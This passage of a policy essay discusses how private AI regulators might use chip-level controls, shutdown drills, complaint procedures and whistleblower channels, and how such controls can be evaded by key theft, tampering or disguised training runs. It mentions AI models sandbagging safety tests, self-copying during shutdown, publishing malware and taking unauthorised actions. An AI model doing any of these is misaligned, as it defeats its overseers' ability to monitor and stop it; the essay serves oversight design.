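A red-team report covers one version of a system, and the company could be running a different one the next day. Controls built into AI chips could show a regulator what software a machine is running, how much computing a company uses and where its chips are. More ambitious designs could also block forbidden work. But a private regulator cannot order a chip maker to build these controls, so it has to obtain them through contracts with developers, cloud providers or insurers, or rely on a law that requires them.

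### Contracts and the Chip Security Act

A chip designer can require monitoring by contract, as Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has done. Its Fleet Intelligence software reports the condition and location of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in November 2026 Nvidia made the software a condition for new cloud companies in South-East Asia that want official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a wider requirement for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for failing to comply.

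Nvidia can insist on these terms because its customers need its chips. A private regulator can bargain only with its certificate or its licensed powers. It could require a developer to turn on the security features its chips already have, rent only from cloud providers that do the same, and send the results to the regulator. An insurer could make the same terms a condition of cover. A contract with a developer cannot add features that a chip lacks. Some developers, such as Google, also design their own chips, so the regulated company would be vouching for the hardware used to check it.

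The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, could put some of these features into exported chips. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). As of November, the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

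Accounts differ on what the Act requires. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) quotes wording that requires "mechanisms that implement location verification", while ZDNet Korea says the committee's version did not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch. Eastland describes the December text as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If that is right, an exporter might be able to comply by keeping better records, without new hardware. In any case, the Act covers chips sent abroad and puts the Commerce Department in charge, so it would not give a Californian auditor information about a data centre in California.

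### Five mechanisms

| Mechanism | What it can establish | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed attestation | The chip is genuine and runs approved built-in software | Available on Nvidia's recent chips |
| Location check | The chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Demonstrated; Nvidia sells no guarantee of precision |
| Metering | How much computing a company used, and for what | Parts exist, but no complete system |
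| Expiring licence | The chip stops certain work unless someone renews its permission | Proposed |
| Programmable guarantee | The chip obeys rules that someone can update | A concept |

Most of these ideas began in national security policy. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, and RAND published a report on hardware controls as an alternative to some export restrictions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how feasible each one is.

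Attestation is the most mature hardware control. In Nvidia's description of its Fleet Intelligence software, a program on the server requests measurements of the chip's firmware (the basic software built into it) and settings. The chip signs them with a secret key whose authenticity can be traced back to Nvidia. Nvidia's verification service then compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on request. Fleet Intelligence can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it can only monitor the older Hopper chips.

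A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. To confirm that the payment agent still runs behind its filter, a regulator would need the server to measure and sign the agent's software as well. Even then, attestation can show that a particular model used a particular amount of computing, but not whether the result was harmful (*Resourced Authority*, 2026). The regulator also has to trust Nvidia to vouch for its own chips. Large models are harder to attest because they run on many chips at once. An Nvidia talk at the CC Summit (2026), a conference on secure computing, described the challenge of attesting dozens of processors and switches as one trusted system.

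### Locating a chip

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

**maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

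If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the signal travels for at most 2.5 milliseconds each way. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so the chip is within about 500 km. Light in a vacuum travels about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 750 km. A regulator that wants certainty should use the larger figure, because radio and laser links through the air are faster than fibre. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, since cables take detours and signing the reply takes time.

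A company can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but it cannot make the reply arrive early. To make a distant chip seem near, the company would have to steal the chip's signing key and put the key in a machine close to the landmark, so the location check is only as secure as the key.

Several landmarks together give a better estimate. If two landmarks 900 km apart both measure 5 milliseconds, the fibre limit puts the chip in a lens-shaped area about 100 km wide and 440 km long. With the stricter limit, the area grows to about 600 km by 1,200 km. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative that uses past delays on each route to find the chip's most likely position. This is more precise, but it gives a probability rather than a hard limit.

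Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location verification on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the method highly feasible within two to four years, though with low precision. Eastland notes that Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible, before Nvidia made its own tracking software compulsory for some customers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify location during audits.

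Locating a chip to within a few hundred kilometres is often enough to tell which country it is in, which is what export officials want to know. A private regulator could use this to check that a developer's chips are roughly where the developer says they are, but not to tell apart two data centres in the same city. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, because customers can rent it from anywhere.

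### Metering a training run

Computing records and suppliers' bills can miss a secret data centre or a disguised training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check training on the chips themselves:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware briefly pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The company stores the copy, and the chip keeps or sends off a hash of it.
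2. For every training run, the company saves a transcript: the data, the settings and the weights at intermediate stages.
3. An inspector selects chips at random, reads their hashes and asks the company for the matching transcripts.
4. On a set of computers that both sides trust, cut off from the outside world, they repeat parts of the training to confirm that each transcript is genuine.

If a transcript is genuine, the inspector can work out how much computing the run used, what kind of data went in and how well the finished model performs on agreed tests. The company doesn't have to hand over the data or the model.

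A larger run takes fewer inspections to catch because it leaves traces on more chips. For a company with 100,000 H100 chips, Shavit calculates that about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of the size he projected for a model with 280 billion parameters. For a run 13 times larger, 60 would be enough. He thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, which is more than either case requires. These figures assume that each chip saves a copy about once every ten days, and they cover only runs that go well past the permitted limit.

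Shavit presents this as a design with several unsolved problems. Data-centre chips also do other heavy work, such as climate modelling, and his system has no simple way to distinguish this work from AI training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and a company could misuse the exempt chips. Pausing chips, storing transcripts and repeating training all cost money. Shavit suggests that companies would accept a 1 per cent overhead much more readily than a 20 per cent overhead.

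Another approach is to measure a chip's electricity use, which varies with the work it is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) comes with a dataset of 930 genuine five-second recordings and 680 adversarial ones, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. The dataset rightly includes adversarial recordings, but its measurements come from one type of chip in a controlled set-up. A regulator would need the method to work on thousands of chips at once.

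### Licences that expire

An operating licence is a signed digital permission that a chip must have before it can do certain work, such as training above a set amount of computing. In *Resourced Authority*, a licence specifies the model, the period, the rules and the maximum amount of computing. The governing body issues it online, and the hardware can then count the computing used and enforce the limit offline. The limit has to be in units that a chip can count, such as operations, running time or tokens.

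The length of the licence determines how quickly a regulator can stop a chip by refusing to renew it. If licences last 90 days and the regulator decides to stop a chip at a random moment, the chip will keep working for another 45 days on average. One-day licences would reduce this to about 12 hours, but a day-long failure of the licensing server could then stop every chip, including those running a hospital's systems. A reasonable compromise is to issue seven-day licences and renew them every day. The server could then fail for several days without stopping any chips, and a company that lost its permission would have to stop within a week. A week is much too long in an emergency, so a regulator would still need another way to shut a system down.

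### Rules enforced by the hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious design, called flexHEG. The manufacturer would seal each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure with another processor, called the "guarantee processor". This processor would monitor all data entering and leaving the chip, and could encrypt, sign or block it.

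Suppose a regulator requires a licence for training runs above a certain size. The guarantee processors in a data centre would exchange signed counts of the computing each chip had done for the run. Together they could prove that the total was below the limit without revealing the exact figure. If the total reached the limit and the company had no licence, the processors would stop the run. If anyone opened a chip's enclosure, the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The processors could also require an update every three months or so and block chips that missed it.

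The options for hardware controls that Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* range from redesigned chips to retrofitted hardware, firmware and ordinary software. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and support simpler rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still called the modules conceptual, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that full governance by the chip itself is not yet available for most hardware. A private regulator starting work now should not depend on that kind of control.

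Even a perfect guarantee processor can enforce only rules that a computer can check. It can count operations, but it can't directly detect whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A rule could require an automatic test of the model during training, and require training to stop if the score is too high. But a developer could train the model to do badly on that test, and Petrie and colleagues consider this a very difficult open problem.

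### Emergency shutdown

No regulator can currently switch off an AI system through its chips. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that Nvidia says its chips have no remote off switch. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip or change its behavior. For now, the developer or its cloud provider has to stop the programs, block access or cut the power.

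California's November 2026 recommendations would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, according to the Governor of California's announcement. CalMatters reports that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, and that the state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

A real shutdown in June 2026 showed what a demonstration should cover. At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a federal order to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for every customer (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*). Anthropic complied within about nine hours of the order, and its other models kept working,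 according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Pulls Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Models* (2026).

The case shows that a developer can withdraw a public model quickly, but also that a shutdown can affect far more people than the order names if the company can't reliably separate those people from other users. Suspending access is a limited measure because it leaves the weights intact, so the company can restart the model later. Nobody has published how long each part of the shutdown took.

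A private regulator should therefore make the company demonstrate a shutdown before an emergency. The drill has to answer four questions.

| Question | What the company must show | Failure that a drill might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What stops? | Public services, internal versions, running agents and scheduled jobs | A research version keeps running |
| Who can order it? | The staff on duty can act at any hour, without waiting for the chief executive | The only person with the password is on a flight |
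| How fast? | The times of the last new request, the last agent action and the last chip to stop | New requests end within a minute, but agents continue for an hour |
| What survives? | A list of every copy of the weights, including backups and copies at cloud partners | A partner is still serving customers |

The payment agent carries out 1 million tasks a month, or about 23 a minute, so a shutdown that takes 20 minutes lets it complete roughly 460 more. The company must also show what happens to half-finished payments and how customers will pay their staff while the agent is off, because managers will hesitate to order a shutdown that causes too much disruption.

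The list of what survives a shutdown should include whatever agents have left on other people's machines. For example, shutting down Mythos 5 would not have removed the malicious software it published during testing. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, and the regulator can only make this clear before the release.

### Testing the controls

An independent laboratory should try to break each hardware control before a regulator relies on it. The chip maker should supply the chips and the designs but should not choose the laboratory. The most useful results are how much time and money an attack takes and whether it works on one chip or thousands. A regulator may be able to tolerate an attack that costs $50,000 per chip, but not one that reveals a key shared by every chip. Shavit notes that, in general, someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine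 its attestation and its control over firmware.

Physical inspection is the second line of defence, because most such attacks leave damage that is hard to hide. In Shavit's procedure, the inspector checks the chip's serial number, reads its logs and looks for signs of tampering. If 1 per cent of a large fleet has been altered, the earlier sampling formula shows that a random sample of 299 chips has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. The sample needed is almost the same size for a fleet of 10,000 chips as for one of 1 million. If inspectors recognise only 80 per cent of altered chips, they need to sample 373 to have the same chance of finding one. The laboratory can measure that percentage with seeded faults, for example by mixing 20 altered chips with 180 sound ones.

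For a company with 100,000 chips, one per cent is 1,000 chips. By Shavit's figures, 1,000 H100s running at full speed could finish the 280-billion-parameter training run in about 115 days. Real training is less efficient and might take two or three times as long, but a regulator worried about secret training would still need to be able to detect a smaller share of altered chips, which means inspecting more chips.

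A sample drawn from the company's own list will miss any altered chips the company leaves off. The regulator should instead draw the sample from the manufacturer's shipping records and ask the company to present each selected chip or prove that it was sold. Each chip presented should then sign a new random number, because an inspector who only counts boxes is easy to fool. Exame reports that in one smuggling case, American prosecutors allege that the accused used replica servers to mislead inspections.

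The laboratory also needs to test the other controls on cases where it already knows the answer. To test a location check, it can put chips at sites the operator doesn't know and pay a team to make distant chips seem close. To test metering, it can plant training jobs, as in a test of compute records, but it should disguise some of them as other work.

Shutdown drills should be unannounced but fall within a period the company has agreed to. Some should include a harmless program that tries to restart itself or copy itself to another machine, since a dangerous agent might do the same. After 20 successful drills in a row, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is no higher than 14 per cent. Annual drills would take 20 years to provide that much evidence, so the regulator should test individual parts of the shutdown more often, such as revoking an agent's passwords.

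### Privacy, power and ways around the controls

Hardware monitoring can reveal a company's plans and its customers' activities. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed how to prevent needlessly broad surveillance among its research questions. Shavit's design reduces the risk by giving inspectors hashes instead of data and by not monitoring personal computers, which he considers unacceptable to police. A private regulator should likewise collect only what it needs, such as a chip's identity, its approximate location and its total computing, and set a date for deleting the records.

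Central control is a more serious problem, because whoever holds the key that signs licences could stop every chip that needs one. A thief who stole the key could do the same, and a government might use it against companies it disliked. The June order shows how contested such decisions can be. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate and argued that the weakness that prompted it was minor and also present in other companies' models.

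One safeguard is to split the key among, say, five organisations and require three to agree before anyone can use it. *Resourced Authority* suggests such a split. Petrie and colleagues list another safeguard, a set of "irrevocably allowed workloads" that no later rule could block. Both would protect users, but splitting the key would slow down urgent decisions, and a permanent permission might turn out to cover something dangerous.

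Older chips create a gap that no new rule can close quickly. In 2023, Shavit noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all. The problem persists, since Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation for Hopper chips. A regulator can require a developer to do its largest training runs on newer chips and count its older ones by hand, but this covers only the chips the regulator knows about.

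More efficient training weakens the controls further. In Shavit's calculation, the number of inspections is inversely proportional to the computing needed for a run, so if better methods let a developer train the same model with a tenth of the computing, the 770 inspections a year would become about 7,700. Adapting an existing model to a harmful purpose may need so few chips that inspectors could not detect it with any sampling scheme. Running a stolen model is even harder to detect because, as Shavit points out, people can do it on consumer hardware.

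For these reasons, hardware controls are best suited to the few developers that train the largest models. A company such as the payment business may own no AI chips and instead send its requests to a developer's model over the internet. Its regulator would learn more from bank statements and planted payments than from monitoring chips.

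## Handling complaints, incident reports and disputes

A customer who finds $5,000 missing may learn of a fault in the payment agent before any inspector does. Hadfield and Clark list "conflict or complaint management procedures" among the tools but do not describe one. Their only example is a drone regulator that lets people "raise flags about drone behavior".

A private regulator needs separate procedures for people who say an AI system has harmed them, for companies and staff who report incidents, and for companies that contest its findings. People with complaints usually want a remedy but have little evidence, while a company reporting an incident has most of the evidence and a reason to play down what happened. When a company contests a finding, the regulator is a party to the dispute, so someone else should decide it.

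The deadlines below are proposals, based partly on European rules for social media disputes and on California's plans for incident reports.

| Step | Complaint from an affected person | Incident report from a company or its staff | Dispute over a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Complaints desk gives a case number at once | Duty officer, at any hour; companies report within 48 hours | Appeals registrar; company files within 14 days of the finding |
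| Triage | Trained officer: 2 hours if someone may be in danger, otherwise 1 working day | Duty officer, within 2 hours | Panel chair decides within 3 days which orders stay in force |
| Evidence | Company preserves the records within 24 hours of notice | Company preserves the records before it repairs anything | Regulator discloses the basis of its finding within 7 days |
| Investigation | Case investigator: 30 days, or 90 if complex | Technical team: first account in 15 days, causes in 90 | Panel of people who took no part in the inspection: 30 days |
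| Remedy | Investigator orders a correction, deletion or payment | Head of enforcement orders containment at once and repairs later | Panel confirms, changes or cancels the finding |
| Appeal | A second investigator, within 30 days | The dispute procedure | The licensing authority or a court |
| Publication | Regulator publishes anonymous decisions and quarterly figures | Regulator publishes a summary within 90 days | Panel publishes its reasons within 14 days, without trade secrets |

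### A complaint about a drone

Suppose a drone with facial recognition follows a woman home. She doesn't know who operates it, so the complaint form should ask when and where she saw the drone, what it did and how to reach her, and let her attach a photograph. It should not require the company's name. She should also receive a case number. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, lists missing reference numbers and incomplete feedback among the reasons social media users can hardly follow up a decision or preserve evidence.

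In a regulatory market, the woman would also have to know which private regulator oversees the operator. A single intake desk, run by the licensing authority for all the private regulators, would be simpler. Each regulator could then compare the time and place she gave with its clients' flight records. It should not search their video for her face, because that would repeat the intrusion she is complaining about.

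The triage officer has to judge how bad the harm could get and whether it is continuing, which may have little to do with how angry the complaint sounds. If the woman is hiding from a violent former partner, the officer should order the operator to switch off facial recognition within two hours. A single case of mistaken identity can wait longer, but ten in a month, all involving one drone model and members of one ethnic group, suggest discrimination and should move up the queue together. The officer can see this pattern only if the complaints software groups cases by model and version. A competitor could fake such a cluster, so it should lead to an investigation and never directly to a penalty.

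The operator must then preserve the flight path, the video, any matches the software made and the model version, and it gets a few days to put things right voluntarily. The regulator should still record a case settled this way as a possible fault. Otherwise, an operator could hide a pattern of faults by paying off complainants one at a time.

### Europe's private dispute bodies

The nearest working model covers social media, not AI. Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave harmful content online. They take the case to a private body certified by a national authority. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven such bodies. All are currently free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. The bodies normally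 have 90 days to decide a case, or up to 180 for complicated ones, according to Prompt Media's *Cum te poți apăra, fără să mergi în instanță, dacă o platformă* (2026). Their decisions are not binding, but platforms must "engage, in good faith" with the bodies, according to Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, describes its procedure in its *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre checks that the dispute is within its scope, asks the platform for the content, and judges whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may rule in the user's favour by default. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues give 2025 figures for another body, User Rights in Berlin, where two of them work.

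| | Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | User Rights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases received | More than 24,000 | 8,749 |
| Cases it could not take | About half | 4,281 |
| Decided against the platform, all decisions | 88% | 84.4% |
| Decided against the platform after a full review | 59% | 72.1% |
| Decisions made without the necessary evidence | 72% | 66% of cases about restricted content |
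| Platform ended up following the body's view | No consistent data | 64.9% |

The 88 per cent figure is misleading because most of it consists of default decisions. Of the centre's 10,285 decisions, 7,378 went to the user only because the platform had not supplied the content. If the platforms had been right in all of those cases, the centre would have overturned their decisions in 17 per cent of all cases. The 59 per cent figure comes from the cases in which platforms cooperated, and these may not be typical.

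Neither figure measures the error rate across all the platforms' decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. Platforms themselves also reversed about 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026).

A default decision may not help the user if the platform can ignore it. In cases handled by User Rights, the outcome matched the body's view nearly 90 per cent of the time for TikTok but only about 13 per cent of the time for Meta's platforms. Fewer than 7 per cent of people who complained about Meta got what they wanted. A private regulator with contractual powers should make its decisions binding on the company up to an agreed sum, while leaving the complainant free to go to court. It should also penalise a failure to supply evidence as a separate breach, because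 otherwise withholding evidence will often be a company's cheapest option.

Companies sometimes have a reason to withhold the disputed content. Black Belt News Network reported in October 2025 that Appeals Centre Europe had decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube, which had sent it no content. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, but has since begun to send content. An AI regulator should decide how it will store and delete such material before it takes its first complaint, since a dispute about a chatbot may involve someone's medical or sexual history.

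The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study published in November 2026, found problems with eligibility, fees, information exchange, how platforms tell users about the scheme, and how decisions are implemented. The Commission is now evaluating the whole Digital Services Act (DSA) and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

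This system probably doesn't cover disputes with ChatGPT. Article 21 serves users of online platforms. The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Act in August 2026, but as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. In November 2026, the governor's expert panel proposed cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, CalMatters reports.

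The payment agent faces 100 unauthorised payment attempts a month. If its controls failed completely and the company did nothing until it had to report, about 50 thefts would succeed under a 15-day deadline, but only about 7 under a 48-hour deadline. At $5,000 each, the losses would be roughly $250,000 and $33,000.

A company can't fully explain a complicated incident in 48 hours, and if it has to try, it will either guess or send something drafted by lawyers. The first report should therefore contain only what happened, who may be affected, whether it is still happening and what evidence the company has preserved. A fuller account can follow within 15 days. If other companies could have the same fault, the regulator should warn them at once without naming the company that reported it.

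A reporting deadline that runs from discovery does not help if nobody looks for incidents. SB 53's deadline for Anthropic's January break-in would not have started running until the company discovered it in August. A private regulator could start the deadline when any employee, contractor or automatic alarm gave the company good reason to suspect an incident, and could require regular searches of old records. Even a competent organisation can struggle to meet a short deadline. The UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI about its agents' unauthorised actions six days after finding them, which would meet a 15-day limit but not a 48-hour one.

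A private regulator also needs a lower reporting threshold than California's. The state's law concerns catastrophes, which it defines as events that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. A payment agent could steal from hundreds of small businesses and still fall far below that threshold. According to *Trust but Verify*, how California should triage the reports it receives is still an open question.

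### The OpenAI dismissals

Staff may know about an incident that their company has not reported, or disagree with its account of one. A dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult their position can be. In early October 2026, the company dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

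Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for dismissing him was the way he communicated with METR. He says the company told him this only verbally and without details. He believes he was actually dismissed for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said the dismissals would discourage the remaining staff from raising concerns.

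OpenAI rejects this account. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that all three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter. It also said that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns" and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. In an earlier statement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling information "outside established company procedures".

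OpenAI has declined to discuss the details in public, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A researcher can also break a confidentiality rule while giving an investigator useful information, so a protected channel has to work whether or not the researcher broke a rule.

The first step should be a written agreement, made before any investigation, on what staff may tell the regulator and its evaluators. Staff who talk to an evaluator are then following an established company procedure, but the company can still discipline someone who sends customer data or model weights to a friend. An employee who is unsure whether the agreement covers a document should be able to tell the regulator that it exists and where to find it. The regulator can then request it formally.

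Reports should go directly to the regulator through a system the company does not run. Anonymous reporters need a code that lets them answer follow-up questions, because many first reports are too vague to investigate. The system should be open to contractors and former employees, as California's panel recommends for the state's whistleblower protections. Irregular hosted several of the tests that went wrong in 2026, so the people best placed to notice a fault may not have worked for the developer.

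The regulator must also be able to check the reasons for a dismissal. The contract could require the company to send written reasons and evidence whenever it dismisses someone who works in a safety role or deals with evaluators. An independent lawyer would read the file in confidence and say within ten days whether the evidence supports the stated reason. The rule must cover everyone in those roles, because if it covered only people who had used the channel, the company could identify them. In a case like OpenAI's, the company could keep its secrets, and the public wouldn't have to rely only on the company's account.

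A private regulator cannot reinstate a dismissed employee unless the law or the company's contract allows it. It can make retaliation a breach with a large penalty, but an employee thinking of reporting a fault will reasonably worry about their salary in the meantime. Fully protecting employees who report faults probably requires legislation.

### When a company contests a finding

ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, already requires them to have a documented process for complaints and appeals. People who took no part in the certification work in question must make or approve the decision on each complaint or appeal. The standard lets each body set its own deadlines.

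Suppose the payment regulator finds that too many planted attempts got past the controls and orders human approval of every payment. The company appeals because three of the attempts used a feature it had already withdrawn. Customers could lose money if the order lapses during the appeal, and the company could lose business for a month over a mistake if the order stays in force. The panel chair should therefore decide within three days, from written submissions, whether the order applies during the appeal, and should leave safety restrictions in place unless the company shows a clear error. Fines and publication can wait for the full decision, because delaying them does little harm.

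The company is entitled to see the evidence against it, including the logs of the three disputed attempts. It may not see secret test material that is still in use, but an independent reviewer can examine that material on the company's behalf. If the facts remain unclear, the panel can order one new test by a different team.

The licensing authority should appoint the panel, because a regulator has a financial reason to give way to a client that may leave for a competitor and a reason to defend any finding it has already announced.

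### Planted complaints

A regulator can test its complaints desk with planted complaints, just as it can test an inspector with seeded faults. For example, a separate team could write 40 complaints that describe serious harm and send them through the public form over several months. If the desk correctly escalates 28 of them, its success rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 55 to 82 per cent. The desk could therefore be missing between about 18 and 45 per cent of serious cases.

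The team should also send 40 trivial complaints to measure false alarms. Some of the serious complaints should be calm, badly spelled or free of technical terms. Suppose the desk escalates 18 of 20 serious complaints in fluent English but only 10 of 20 from people writing in a second language. The total is still 28 of 40, but if the desk treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large less than 2 per cent of the time. The regulator would do better to fix its translation than to retrain the whole desk.

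Planted complaints can do damage if someone acts on them, so one manager should hold the sealed list of planted cases and stop each one before it leads to an order against a real company or takes an officer away from a real emergency.

A regulator should test complaint handling through the channel that ordinary people use. *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, from INACH, found that platforms removed over 85 per cent of the illegal content that expert organisations flagged through special channels. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess content flagged through the ordinary channel. A regulator that tested only the experts' channel would have concluded that the system worked well.

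TikTok's median response time in the same monitoring was half an hour, but it left nearly 80 per cent of the content online. The regulator should therefore measure speed and accuracy separately. It should publish the median response time and the times for the slowest tenth of cases, and count unanswered complaints as still running. If it left them out, it could improve its average by ignoring difficult cases.

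Reversals on appeal are a useful measure too, but hard to interpret. A panel that reverses none of 30 findings may be reviewing excellent work or approving everything it sees. To tell the difference, the licensing authority can slip old case files with a deliberate error into the panel's workload. It should also have a random sample of unappealed findings re-examined, because small companies may accept a wrong finding when an appeal would cost more than the penalty.

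### Harms that nobody reports

A low number of complaints is weak evidence that a system harms few people. Suppose a biased recruitment system unfairly rejects 1,000 applicants. Perhaps 5 per cent suspect the software, a fifth of those know where to complain, and half of those do, so the regulator receives five complaints. If an advertising campaign tripled the share who knew where to complain, the regulator would receive fifteen, although the system had not changed.

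Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. During that year it began to accept cases about Instagram and suspended accounts, and user groups sent it more disputes. The rise is good evidence that more people could reach the centre, but not that platforms' conduct had become nine times worse. If the licensing authority lowered a private regulator's score for every complaint it received, the regulator would have a reason to make its complaint form harder to find.

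Some victims cannot complain because they do not know anything happened. The first two organisations that Anthropic contacted about break-ins by its models had noticed nothing, and someone a drone identifies from 100 metres away may never find out.

The regulator can estimate part of the gap by comparing separate sources, as with two red teams' lists of faults. If the payment company reports 12 incidents and complaints independently reveal 10, with 4 appearing in both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 4, or 30. The two sources together found 18, so about 12 are missing. That is probably an underestimate, because customers are likely to complain about the same large thefts that the company notices.

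A survey reaches people who appear in neither source. The regulator could pick 500 of the payment company's 5,000 customers at random and help them check their bank statements against their invoices. If 10 find an unauthorised payment and only one of them had complained, the best estimate is that about 100 customers have lost money and roughly nine in ten of them did not complain. Applicants rejected by recruitment software have no statement to check, so the regulator would need people to reassess a random sample of rejected applications.

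## Managing the regulator's conflicts of interest

In a regulatory market, a company chooses and pays its regulator and can leave for another. A private regulator that reports a serious fault may therefore lose the client, while overlooking the fault may attract several more. This can happen without bribery, because a manager hiring an auditor will tend to prefer the firm whose last inspection went smoothly, and auditors know this.

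### What leniency is worth

Suppose a client pays its regulator $2 million a year. The client will stay for another five years if the regulator overlooks a fault, but will leave at once if the regulator reports it. The regulator's licence is worth $50 million, and if it overlooks the fault, it has a 2 per cent chance of losing the licence.

**gain from leniency = $2 million × 5 = $10 million**

**expected loss = 0.02 × $50 million = $1 million**

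The gain from leniency is ten times the expected loss. Honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of losing the licence were above 20 per cent. Even if the client might have stayed anyway, leniency is profitable as long as it raises the chance of keeping the client by more than 10 percentage points.

The result depends on the assumptions. A regulator that keeps 20 per cent of its fees as profit gains only $2 million. If the 2 per cent risk recurs every year for five years, the total risk is nearly 10 per cent and the expected loss is $4.8 million. With both corrections, honesty is more profitable. Delay makes dishonesty more attractive, because at a discount rate of 10 per cent, losing $50 million ten years from now costs only about $19 million in today's money. A licensing authority can do little about a regulator's profit margin, but it can raise the chance of detection and shorten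 the delay.

### Credit rating agencies before 2008

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. The large American agencies sold their ratings to investors until the 1970s, when they began to charge the borrowers instead. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. A bank that disliked the rating it expected from one agency could go to another.

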